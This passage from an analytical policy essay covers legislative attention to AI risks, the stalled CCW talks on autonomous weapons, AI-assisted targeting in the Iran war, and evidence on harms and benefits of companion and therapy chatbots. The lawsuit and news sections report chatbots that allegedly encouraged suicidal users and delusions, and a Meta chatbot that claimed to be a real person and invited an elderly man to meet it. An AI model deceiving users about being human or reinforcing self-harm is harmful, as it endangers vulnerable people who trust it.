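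The order is the reverse of the federal one. This suggests that what lawmakers write about depends heavily on what they are responsible for, in which case attention to weapons in Washington or Geneva need not take a state legislature's attention away from everyday risks. But the percentages amount to about five reports against three, and a passing remark counted as much as a long discussion. The committees also seem not to have meant companionship, since Migineishvili and colleagues describe the concern as overreliance in decision-making and list it as a risk in education.

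If something is drawing these committees' attention away from everyday harms, it is probably the hope that AI will benefit their states, especially economically, and not the fear of killer robots. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each of the 18 reports 0, 1 or 2 points for how thoroughly it discussed benefits, and the same for risks, in each of nine areas. The reports together could therefore score up to 36 for benefits and 36 for risks in each area. They scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks on government services, and 23 and 17 on health. Eleven of the committees gave economic growth as a reason for their work. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups, about what Olson's theory of organised interests would predict.

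### What would settle the matter

The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that dramatic risks take attention from everyday ones, but it cannot rule the idea out. None of these studies follows the same lawmakers over time. A better test would record how many hearing days, bills and staff hours a legislature gave to military AI and to companion chatbots each month. If the two compete, attention to chatbots should fall when attention to military AI rises.

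To test whether dramatic risks take attention away from everyday ones, researchers would have to measure the time spent on each and not just its share of the total. Suppose a legislature held ten days of hearings on AI one year, five on weapons and five on chatbots. The next year it held twenty, fourteen on weapons and six on chatbots. The share for chatbots would have fallen from 50% to 30%, although they got an extra day. Rising interest in AI can also hide competition between the two subjects, because it increases the time spent on both. Chatbots might have got nine days in the second year if weapons had not taken so many.

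One way to test whether military AI takes attention away from chatbots is to look at events whose timing has nothing to do with chatbots, such as the yearly defence bill in the US Congress or a diplomatic session in Geneva scheduled long in advance. If chatbot hearings regularly dropped around those dates and did not catch up afterwards, that would be good evidence that the two subjects compete for attention. The best people to study would be members of Congress who sit on both a defence committee and one that handles consumer products, since they have to divide their time between the two. The diplomats in Geneva would be a poor choice because they would not have worked on chatbots anyway.

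## Have the talks on autonomous weapons produced law?

The talks have not produced law. Since 2013 the parties to the CCW have agreed on a set of principles, a series of reports and several mandates to continue the talks, but no court or treaty body can enforce any of these. A large majority of the governments involved say they want a treaty, which raises the question of why they still do not have one.

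### From a campaign to eleven principles

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. The following April, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched a coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, to campaign for a treaty. A month later Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, asked the Human Rights Council to call for a pause in developing such weapons.

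Panellists at the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, recalled that the discussions began in the UN Human Rights Council and moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2013. In hindsight, the move set the campaign back considerably, because the CCW, unlike the council, cannot decide by majority. But it made sense at the time. The CCW's members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, the countries a treaty would most need to bind, and in 1995 its members had banned blinding lasers before armies adopted them widely.

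Governments held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016, each lasting four or five days. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party, which has usually met for about ten days a year. The group was supposed to start work in August 2017 but first met in November because some states had not paid their dues.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under the principles, states should also consider the risks of hacking and of terrorists getting hold of the weapons, and policymakers should not describe the technology as if it were human. Much of this restated law that already bound the same governments, which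 is probably why all of them could accept it.

Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes two prohibitions that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN support. One would ban unpredictable weapons, whose operators cannot foresee the effects of using force, and the other would ban weapons that target people. According to the RCRC Conference panellists, other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, on how long and over what area they operate, and on how humans supervise them. Israel's Harpy drone, which attacks radars, would probably fall under these limits rather than either ban.

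About every five years, the CCW holds a review conference where its parties can decide to negotiate new law. In December 2021, many governments used the conference to press for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia, the United States and India were among those opposed, and the conference gave the expert group another year for discussion. Supporters of a treaty then sought support elsewhere. In February 2023, as the ICRC noted, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for urgent negotiations.

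### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly suited the campaign better because every country has one vote and none has a veto. Austria and 43 co-sponsors proposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 164 states voted for it, according to the ICRC. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member. The full Assembly votes again some weeks later, usually with a similar result.

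| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The vote totals have hardly moved, but the United States changed its vote after President Trump returned to office. The five opponents on 29 October 2026 were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

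The requests in the resolutions did change. In 2023 the Assembly mainly wanted a report from the Secretary-General, and in 2024 it arranged two days of consultations in New York. The 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". But an instrument need not be a treaty, so a government could vote for this and still oppose binding rules. Such resolutions are also only recommendations. The votes are good evidence that most governments want progress on the subject, but weaker evidence that 163 of them would sign a treaty.

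### The Review Conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC had jointly asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026. They repeated the appeal that August, and ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as calling the coming Review Conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules.

By late October there were two proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW) within 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of 2028.

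The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traced the dispute to the rights of observers. The issue was still causing anger on the last day, when delegates from Egypt, which was not a full member, shouted at the chair over the exclusion of several non-member countries.

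By the middle of the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that supported such an instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiation commits a government to very little, so the number of firm supporters was probably lower.

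Opposition also extended beyond the two countries blamed most. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also lists European and NATO states in general, along with China and Iran, as supporting or willing to accept a new protocol. These overlapping lists are hard to reconcile unless some governments were willing to negotiate a protocol but hoped for something weaker. China's willingness also needs qualifying, because it has in the past defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that they include only those nobody can switch off once launched.

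The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Supporters of a treaty replied that governments wrote the laws of war with human decisions in mind, not automated targeting. The American delegation also suggested allowing five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the *Guardian* that states can negotiate a whole treaty in 15 months.

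### How consensus weakened the text

Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single objection is enough to stop a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft mandate changed as the chairs looked for wording that nobody would block. (He edits the newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the drafts is the most detailed one.)

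| When | What the draft mandate offered |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "negotiate" and "protocol" marked as disputed and weaker words offered beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
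| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiations on an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will then decide, again by consensus, so any one of them can still block a treaty.

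The draft moved in one direction because any party can block a text under consensus. As an illustration, possible texts could be scored from 0 (no mandate) to 10 (negotiations on a treaty with prohibitions). In a hypothetical case, 98 of the 128 parties would accept a 10, another 29 would accept nothing above a 5, and one would accept nothing above a 2. A majority vote would produce a 10, but consensus would produce a 2 at most, even if 127 parties supported a 10.

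The supporters could have refused a weak text, but the expert group's mandate was ending and the talks might have lapsed. Russia could accept that outcome more easily than they could. A state that is content with no agreement can keep winning concessions from states that fear having none. According to Løvold, Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If true, he had little to offer in return for the concessions.

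The United States' contribution is harder to judge. Løvold holds the two powers jointly responsible. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was deliberately filibustering, whereas American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. But under consensus, a government that dislikes a text can stay quiet while another objects. If Russia had given way, the Americans or others might have objected, and the outcome doesn't show how many would have.

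### A step forward or an empty agreement?

The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called the result "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss argued that the consensus rule had left no chance of an immediate treaty mandate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told ABC News that the result was a "significant achievement", though she admitted that the glass might be half full or half empty.

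The ICRC disagreed and, in a statement quoted by Jurist, regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots had said beforehand that states should reject a mandate without a specified outcome, and it called this mandate diluted.

The wording of the earlier mandates gives the Swiss some support. In 2021 the parties asked the expert group to work out "possible measures". In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and in 2026 for an instrument. A complete draft could be useful even to states that later take it elsewhere. But the 2023 and 2026 mandates both left open whether the instrument would be binding, which is the question that matters most to the ICRC and the one on which the military powers have the most to lose.

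The new draft may also have little substance. In September 2026 the expert group adopted a report that Løvold considers heavily watered down, after objections from the same two powers. The group also needs consensus among states, so those that weakened the mandate can do the same to the text.

### Weapons that governments did ban

Slow talks are not unusual in disarmament, but governments have banned weapons before, three times since 1995 in cases that campaigners often cite.

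In 1995 CCW member states adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue in the 1980s, and the ICRC had gathered experts to study it. The United States was developing such weapons, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. That September the Pentagon dropped its opposition to a ban, and the protocol followed within weeks. It still let armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if those lasers sometimes damage someone's eyes.

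Governments negotiated the ban on landmines outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's members had tightened their existing rules on mines, but because they needed consensus, they could not agree on anything close to a ban. Canada then invited governments that wanted one to meet in Ottawa that October, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in a little over a year to sign a treaty. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and left the talks when it did not get them.

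Something similar happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Israel's use of them in southern Lebanon in 2006 left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets in fields and villages. The CCW's review conference that November would not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo the following February. In May 2008, after the 15 months Docherty mentioned, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. The CCW's talks on a weaker protocol continued until they collapsed in 2011.

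| Weapon | Where states agreed | Could one state block the text? | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | CCW | Yes | All joined |
| Landmines, 1997 | Separate conference | No | All stayed out |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Separate conference | No | All stayed out |
| Autonomous weapons | No agreement so far in the CCW | Yes | No treaty to join |

Military value seems to explain much of the difference. Blinding lasers were a minor weapon that no army depended on, and the major powers kept every other military use of lasers. Mines were more useful, but a 1996 ICRC study by a former British officer reviewed past wars and concluded that mines had rarely made much difference. Autonomy is becoming more valuable. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack without the link has an advantage. A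 government could give up blinding lasers without expecting to lose a war over it, but it may doubt that it could do the same with autonomous drones.

A weapon can also become more valuable after it is banned. Five states bordering Russia have now left the landmine treaty, and in 2025 one of them, Lithuania, became the first country to leave the treaty on cluster munitions. These departures suggest that it would be hard to get states near a likely front line to join a new treaty, though they don't show that the existing ones failed, since most members remain.

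The forum also mattered. The CCW has produced law by consensus, but it last adopted a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Supporters of bans on mines and cluster munitions got each ban only after they stopped trying to persuade opposing states. Løvold thinks governments serious about autonomous weapons will now have to do the same.

The states that want rules on autonomous weapons could also use the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Resolutions on autonomous weapons have received around 160 votes there, so a treaty might pass the same way, although its supporters would need to agree on a text first. Russia and the United States would almost certainly not join. The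 treaty could still bind its members and perhaps discourage other states from exporting the weapons, but it would not restrict the armies of states that stayed out.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines could also introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs, at a time when the ICRC estimated that mines were killing or injuring about 2,000 people a month. Stop Killer Robots has had to talk mostly about the future. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported one, but agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and few people vote on the issue. Victims are probably not essential, since the campaign against blinding lasers succeeded with very few, but it asked governments to give up much less.

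The campaign on autonomous weapons may be losing its role as an early warning. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the weapons as already here and spreading fast. Brazil's delegate said the same in Geneva and added that the rules were late. Wider use could bring the victims and photographs that helped earlier campaigns, but it would also give more armies a weapon they want to keep.

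### The political declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have also made promises about military AI outside the CCW. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in The Hague. The United States launched a political declaration there on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 countries have since endorsed. These countries promise, for example, to review the legality of new systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

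The declaration covers AI decision support as well as weapons, so it is broader than the Geneva talks. But it is not binding, and each government that endorses it judges its own compliance. Governments did not have to give up any weapon to endorse it, which may be why it gained support so quickly.

Even voluntary commitments seem to have become harder to agree on at the later summits. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. The American refusal to sign a voluntary document weakens the claim that Washington objects to a treaty only because it would be binding.

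### What the talks leave out

The Geneva mandate covers autonomous weapons but not the AI decision-support systems that armies already use. Bot Mutiny, citing the *Guardian*, reports that Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran.

Maven, the American system, runs on software from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds. Planners may have chosen many of the targets long before the war, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent checking each one.

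One strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir disputes the last of these and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

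Maven was reportedly also using Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

The explanations officials have given would call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, planners working with paper maps might have made the same mistake, and the remedy is to check old target lists better. If somebody ignored a warning, command failed. If officers trusted the software's proposal because it came from the software, human approval did not protect the school as defenders of decision support say it should. All three may be true. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed, and it would be premature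 to call Minab a proven case of AI killing civilians.

A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to the strike if, as Amodei's account implies, a person approved the target. Existing law did apply, because attackers must take feasible precautions however they find a target. This partly supports the American and Russian claim that humanitarian law already covers the new technology. But the law helps the families in Minab only if someone establishes what happened, and the armed forces that carried out the strike are investigating it themselves.

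Speed may also make human approval less meaningful. Bot Mutiny cites media investigations that found the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 50 officers divided them equally, each would have three minutes per decision. An officer could notice an obvious error in that time but could hardly order new satellite images or phone someone who knew the town. A treaty on autonomous weapons still might not cover the system, because a human approves each decision.

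Some campaigners now want to close this gap. After the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" among the autonomous weapons technology already on the battlefield. The expert group could address this by defining human control strictly enough that a rushed approval no longer counts. The text would then cover software like Maven. But the United States would have to accept limits on a system it has just used in a war, and under the CCW's rules it could have them removed by objecting alone.

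## How much harm companion and care AI does

A strike killed the children in Minab, though AI's part in it remains unsettled. Deaths linked to chatbots are harder to explain, because suicide usually has several causes and the chatbot may or may not have been one of them. Most of what the public knows comes from lawsuits, which describe individual tragedies in detail but give little evidence of how often they happen.

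### The cases behind the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies that October. According to Dawn, she alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on *Game of Thrones*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health.

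The suit also named Google. The app's founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle this suit and others in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case, and JURIST reported that the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. No jury heard the evidence. A company may settle because it expects to lose or to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

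The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in the spring of 2025, brought the first suit of this kind against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes their complaint. Adam started using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. The parents allege that it isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 times Adam mentioned suicide, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, and that the company never stopped the conversations.

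Those counts can be checked against the transcripts, but the 1,275 mentions of suicide could include many attempts to help, since a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. The number of flags is more damaging because it suggests that the company had the means to notice what was happening.

OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. It said its own filing included "difficult facts" about his mental health and life, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

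A California court has since combined this suit with similar ones. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' case, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding included 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT had talked to Mathias about ancient philosophy and convinced him that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

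OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so it falls outside product liability law. The court does not seem to have ruled on this by early December, and no jury appears to have reached a verdict in any of the 33 suits.

Journalists brought two other well-known deaths to light. One was that of a Belgian man whose widow told the newspaper *La Libre* in 2023 that he would still be alive if he had not talked to a chatbot on the app Chai. Fraser and colleagues say the exchanges reinforced his suicidal thoughts. His widow had seen the messages, so she knew what the chatbot wrote. But he had already become severely anxious about climate change, and she could not know what he would have done without the app. No court seems to have examined the case.

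*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that the other man, 76-year-old Thongbue Wongbandue, was fatally injured on his way to meet "Billie", a Meta chatbot that had claimed to be a real person. He may have had cognitive difficulties after a stroke. The chatbot's role is easier to establish here than in the suicides, since he probably would not have set out to meet Billie without an invitation. Horwitz also found that Meta's guidelines allowed its chatbots to claim to be real. Legislators have mostly turned to age checks and suicide protocols, neither of which would have protected Wongbandue.

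Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over a wider range of harms. Bernard and Hendrix list encouragement of delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Much of this has little to do with companionship, although people may be more willing to take bad advice from a chatbot they regard as a friend.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

Researchers can't work out how often chatbots contribute to a death without knowing how many such deaths there are, how many of those people would have died anyway, and how many people use chatbots. Lawsuits don't provide any of these numbers. Fraser and colleagues think the known cases are an undercount, because coroners and doctors rarely record whether someone had been talking to an AI. A case usually becomes public only if relatives find the messages, understand them and decide to speak.

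On the other hand, some of the known cases may be coincidences. In OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company gave ChatGPT's audience as more than 900 million people a week. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that average rate, and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, there would still be about 81,000 suicides among them every year:

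900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000

Many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. The real number may differ, since users are probably younger and richer than the average person. But lawyers could find hundreds of distressing transcripts even if chatbots were harmless.

By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 800 more people would die each year, many times the number of deaths in the lawsuits. National statistics wouldn't reveal this, because suicide rates often move by more than 1% from one year to the next. Nor would lawsuits reveal the roughly 800 people saved each year if ChatGPT lowered the rate by 1%.

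Harm that follows chatbot use may also have earlier causes. Jaswant Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had discussed his plan with a Replika chatbot that encouraged him. But months before he downloaded the app, he had reportedly applied for jobs that would bring him close to the royal family. The chatbot could still have strengthened his resolve. Fraser and colleagues treat such incidents as "sentinel events", meaning that they show a plausible way for serious harm to occur without proving that chatbots generally cause it. That seems right, and one well-documented case is enough reason to fix a particular fault, such as a chatbot claiming to be human.

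Better records would help with the first missing number. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Kelly, wrote to companies including OpenAI and Microsoft asking whether they track deaths, hospitalisations and financial losses among users of their companion products. The senators had to ask, which suggests that no public record exists. A company can search its conversations for signs of danger, but it usually won't learn that a user has died unless somebody tells it.

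### What OpenAI's figure measures

The most widely quoted number comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. For suicidal planning or intent, the estimate was 0.15%. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the estimates to the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week, which gives 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning or intent.

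| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. In the first row, the share of messages counts both explicit and implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the share of users counts only explicit ones.

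People often misquote the 0.15% figure. Fraser and colleagues apply it to "interactions", but OpenAI counted users who had at least one such conversation during the week. A person in crisis may have many, so the number of conversations could be well above 1.2 million. If the share of users had stayed the same, it would have equaled 1.35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users in February 2026.

The figure sounds less surprising beside the rate of suicidal thoughts in the general population. In the US government's yearly survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the year 2023, and about 1.4% had made a plan. OpenAI's category is closer to the second group. To compare a yearly share with a weekly one, we need to know how long planning lasts. If it lasts *w* weeks on average, the share of people who are planning in any given week is

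1.4% × *w* / 52

This equals 0.15% when *w* is about 5.6. If American adults who planned a suicide spent five or six weeks planning it, and all of them told ChatGPT, the company would have found about 0.15% even if the chatbot had made no one suicidal. Those assumptions are generous, and most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States, so the comparison shows only that 0.15% isn't obviously higher than the ordinary level of distress.

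The detection method adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI warns that a search for something rare has to tolerate false alarms. Suppose 1,000 in every million users were planning suicide, and the system caught 900 of them but also wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, or about 600 people. It would flag about 1,500 users in total, or 0.15%, and two-fifths of those flags would be wrong. A system could also miss people who hint at their plans without stating them.

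The 1.2 million figure therefore measures how many people bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. To know how much harm follows, we would also need to know how ChatGPT answers them and what they do next. OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so we cannot conclude that 9% of real users in crisis got a bad answer.

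For real conversations, it reported only a relative improvement, an estimated 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies, and did not say how many there had been before. If 1% of the 1.2 million people got a seriously bad reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. The clinicians who judged such replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI published nothing on the second question, what users do afterwards. ChatGPT may do more good than harm here, because a person who would never call a helpline may confide in a chatbot, which can give them the number.

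### What trials of companionship have found

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence because researchers randomly assign people to products. The best-known experiment on this subject is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Seven of the researchers were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four were at OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever the person liked).

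The version of the chatbot and the topic of conversation had statistically significant effects on loneliness, but these were too small for most people to notice. After adjusting for how long people chatted, Fang and colleagues found that users of the neutral voice ended the month 0.04 points less lonely than users of text, on a scale from 1 to 4, and users of the expressive voice 0.03 points less lonely. Talking about personal subjects left people 0.03 points lonelier than talking freely. At the start, the standard deviation of loneliness (roughly, how far a typical participant was from the average) was 0.77 points.

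The result that drew the most attention was that people who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The coefficient for loneliness was 0.03. If that means points per extra minute a day, someone who chatted for 15 minutes would end up 0.3 points lonelier than someone who chatted for 5, a much larger difference than any between the versions.

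But the participants chose how long to chat. Someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more. The voice groups provide a rough check. People randomly assigned the expressive voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, against 4.35 for those assigned text, and the assignment caused this difference. If each extra minute really added 0.03 points of loneliness, the expressive voice would have added about 0.05 points through longer use, slightly more than the 0.03 it seemed to take away. The voice's overall effect on loneliness was therefore probably close to zero.

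The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell by 0.02 points across all the participants, and they socialised less, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial also had few very heavy users. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day and the maximum was under 28, and 71.5% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot. We therefore can't learn much from the experiment about a teenager who talks to one for three hours every night.

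Some studies have found clearer short-term benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In one experiment, people used a companion every day for a week, and it kept helping. The chatbots seemed to help mainly because people felt heard. This is good evidence that the relief is real, but a week is too short to show whether people come to rely on the app or see less of their friends.

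Longer experiments have been less encouraging. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had about 300 first-year students spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another student picked at random, or writing a short journal entry each day. Students who texted a person became less lonely, while those who texted the chatbot did no better than those who kept a journal. A chatbot may still be better than nothing for someone with no one to text, but introducing lonely students to each other seems to work better where a university can do it.

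Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, ran larger trials with 3,532 people in total. They varied how strongly a language model sought a relationship with the user, and followed some of the participants for a month. The relationship-seeking versions were more appealing at first. Over the month, people enjoyed them less but became more attached to them and more inclined to look for AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this with how dependence develops, when someone keeps wanting a thing after it has stopped giving much pleasure. They detected neither improvement nor decline in participants' psychological or social health after a month of use.

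Surveys of existing users are more favourable, but they leave out people who tried an app and gave it up. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from killing themselves. These reports deserve as much weight as the lawsuits, but they have the same weakness, because nobody can know what those students would have done without the app. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) conclude that many people benefit from companion chatbots, but that there is too little research on the effects of long-term use. They also suggest that benefit and harm may both grow as a chatbot becomes more human-like, in which case a maker could not remove the danger without making the product less comforting.

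### Therapy chatbots and robots for older people

The strongest result for any product in this field comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College. In a trial they published in 2025, they recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave about half of them the chatbot for four weeks and kept the rest on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, which is a large effect by the usual conventions for psychological treatments.

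The trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, which is a weak comparison because people on a waiting list know they are getting no help and may put off getting better. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, so an app that anyone can download and nobody monitors might do worse. The trial shows that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can help people who are ill, but it is not evidence that Character.AI or ChatGPT does the same.

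Research on companions for older people began well before large language models. The best-studied product is Paro, a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked. Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 residents of a New Zealand care home to sessions with Paro or the home's usual activities. After 12 weeks, loneliness had fallen in the Paro group compared with the other residents.

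The largest trial leaves it unclear whether the robotics matter. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes gave residents Paro, a robotic seal, for 15 minutes three times a week over ten weeks. Others gave them the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and the rest continued usual care. Residents with the working robot looked at it and talked to it more than those with the switched-off one. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who had only usual care, but on those measures the working robot was not clearly better than the switched-off one. On a separate questionnaire about agitation, the groups did not differ.

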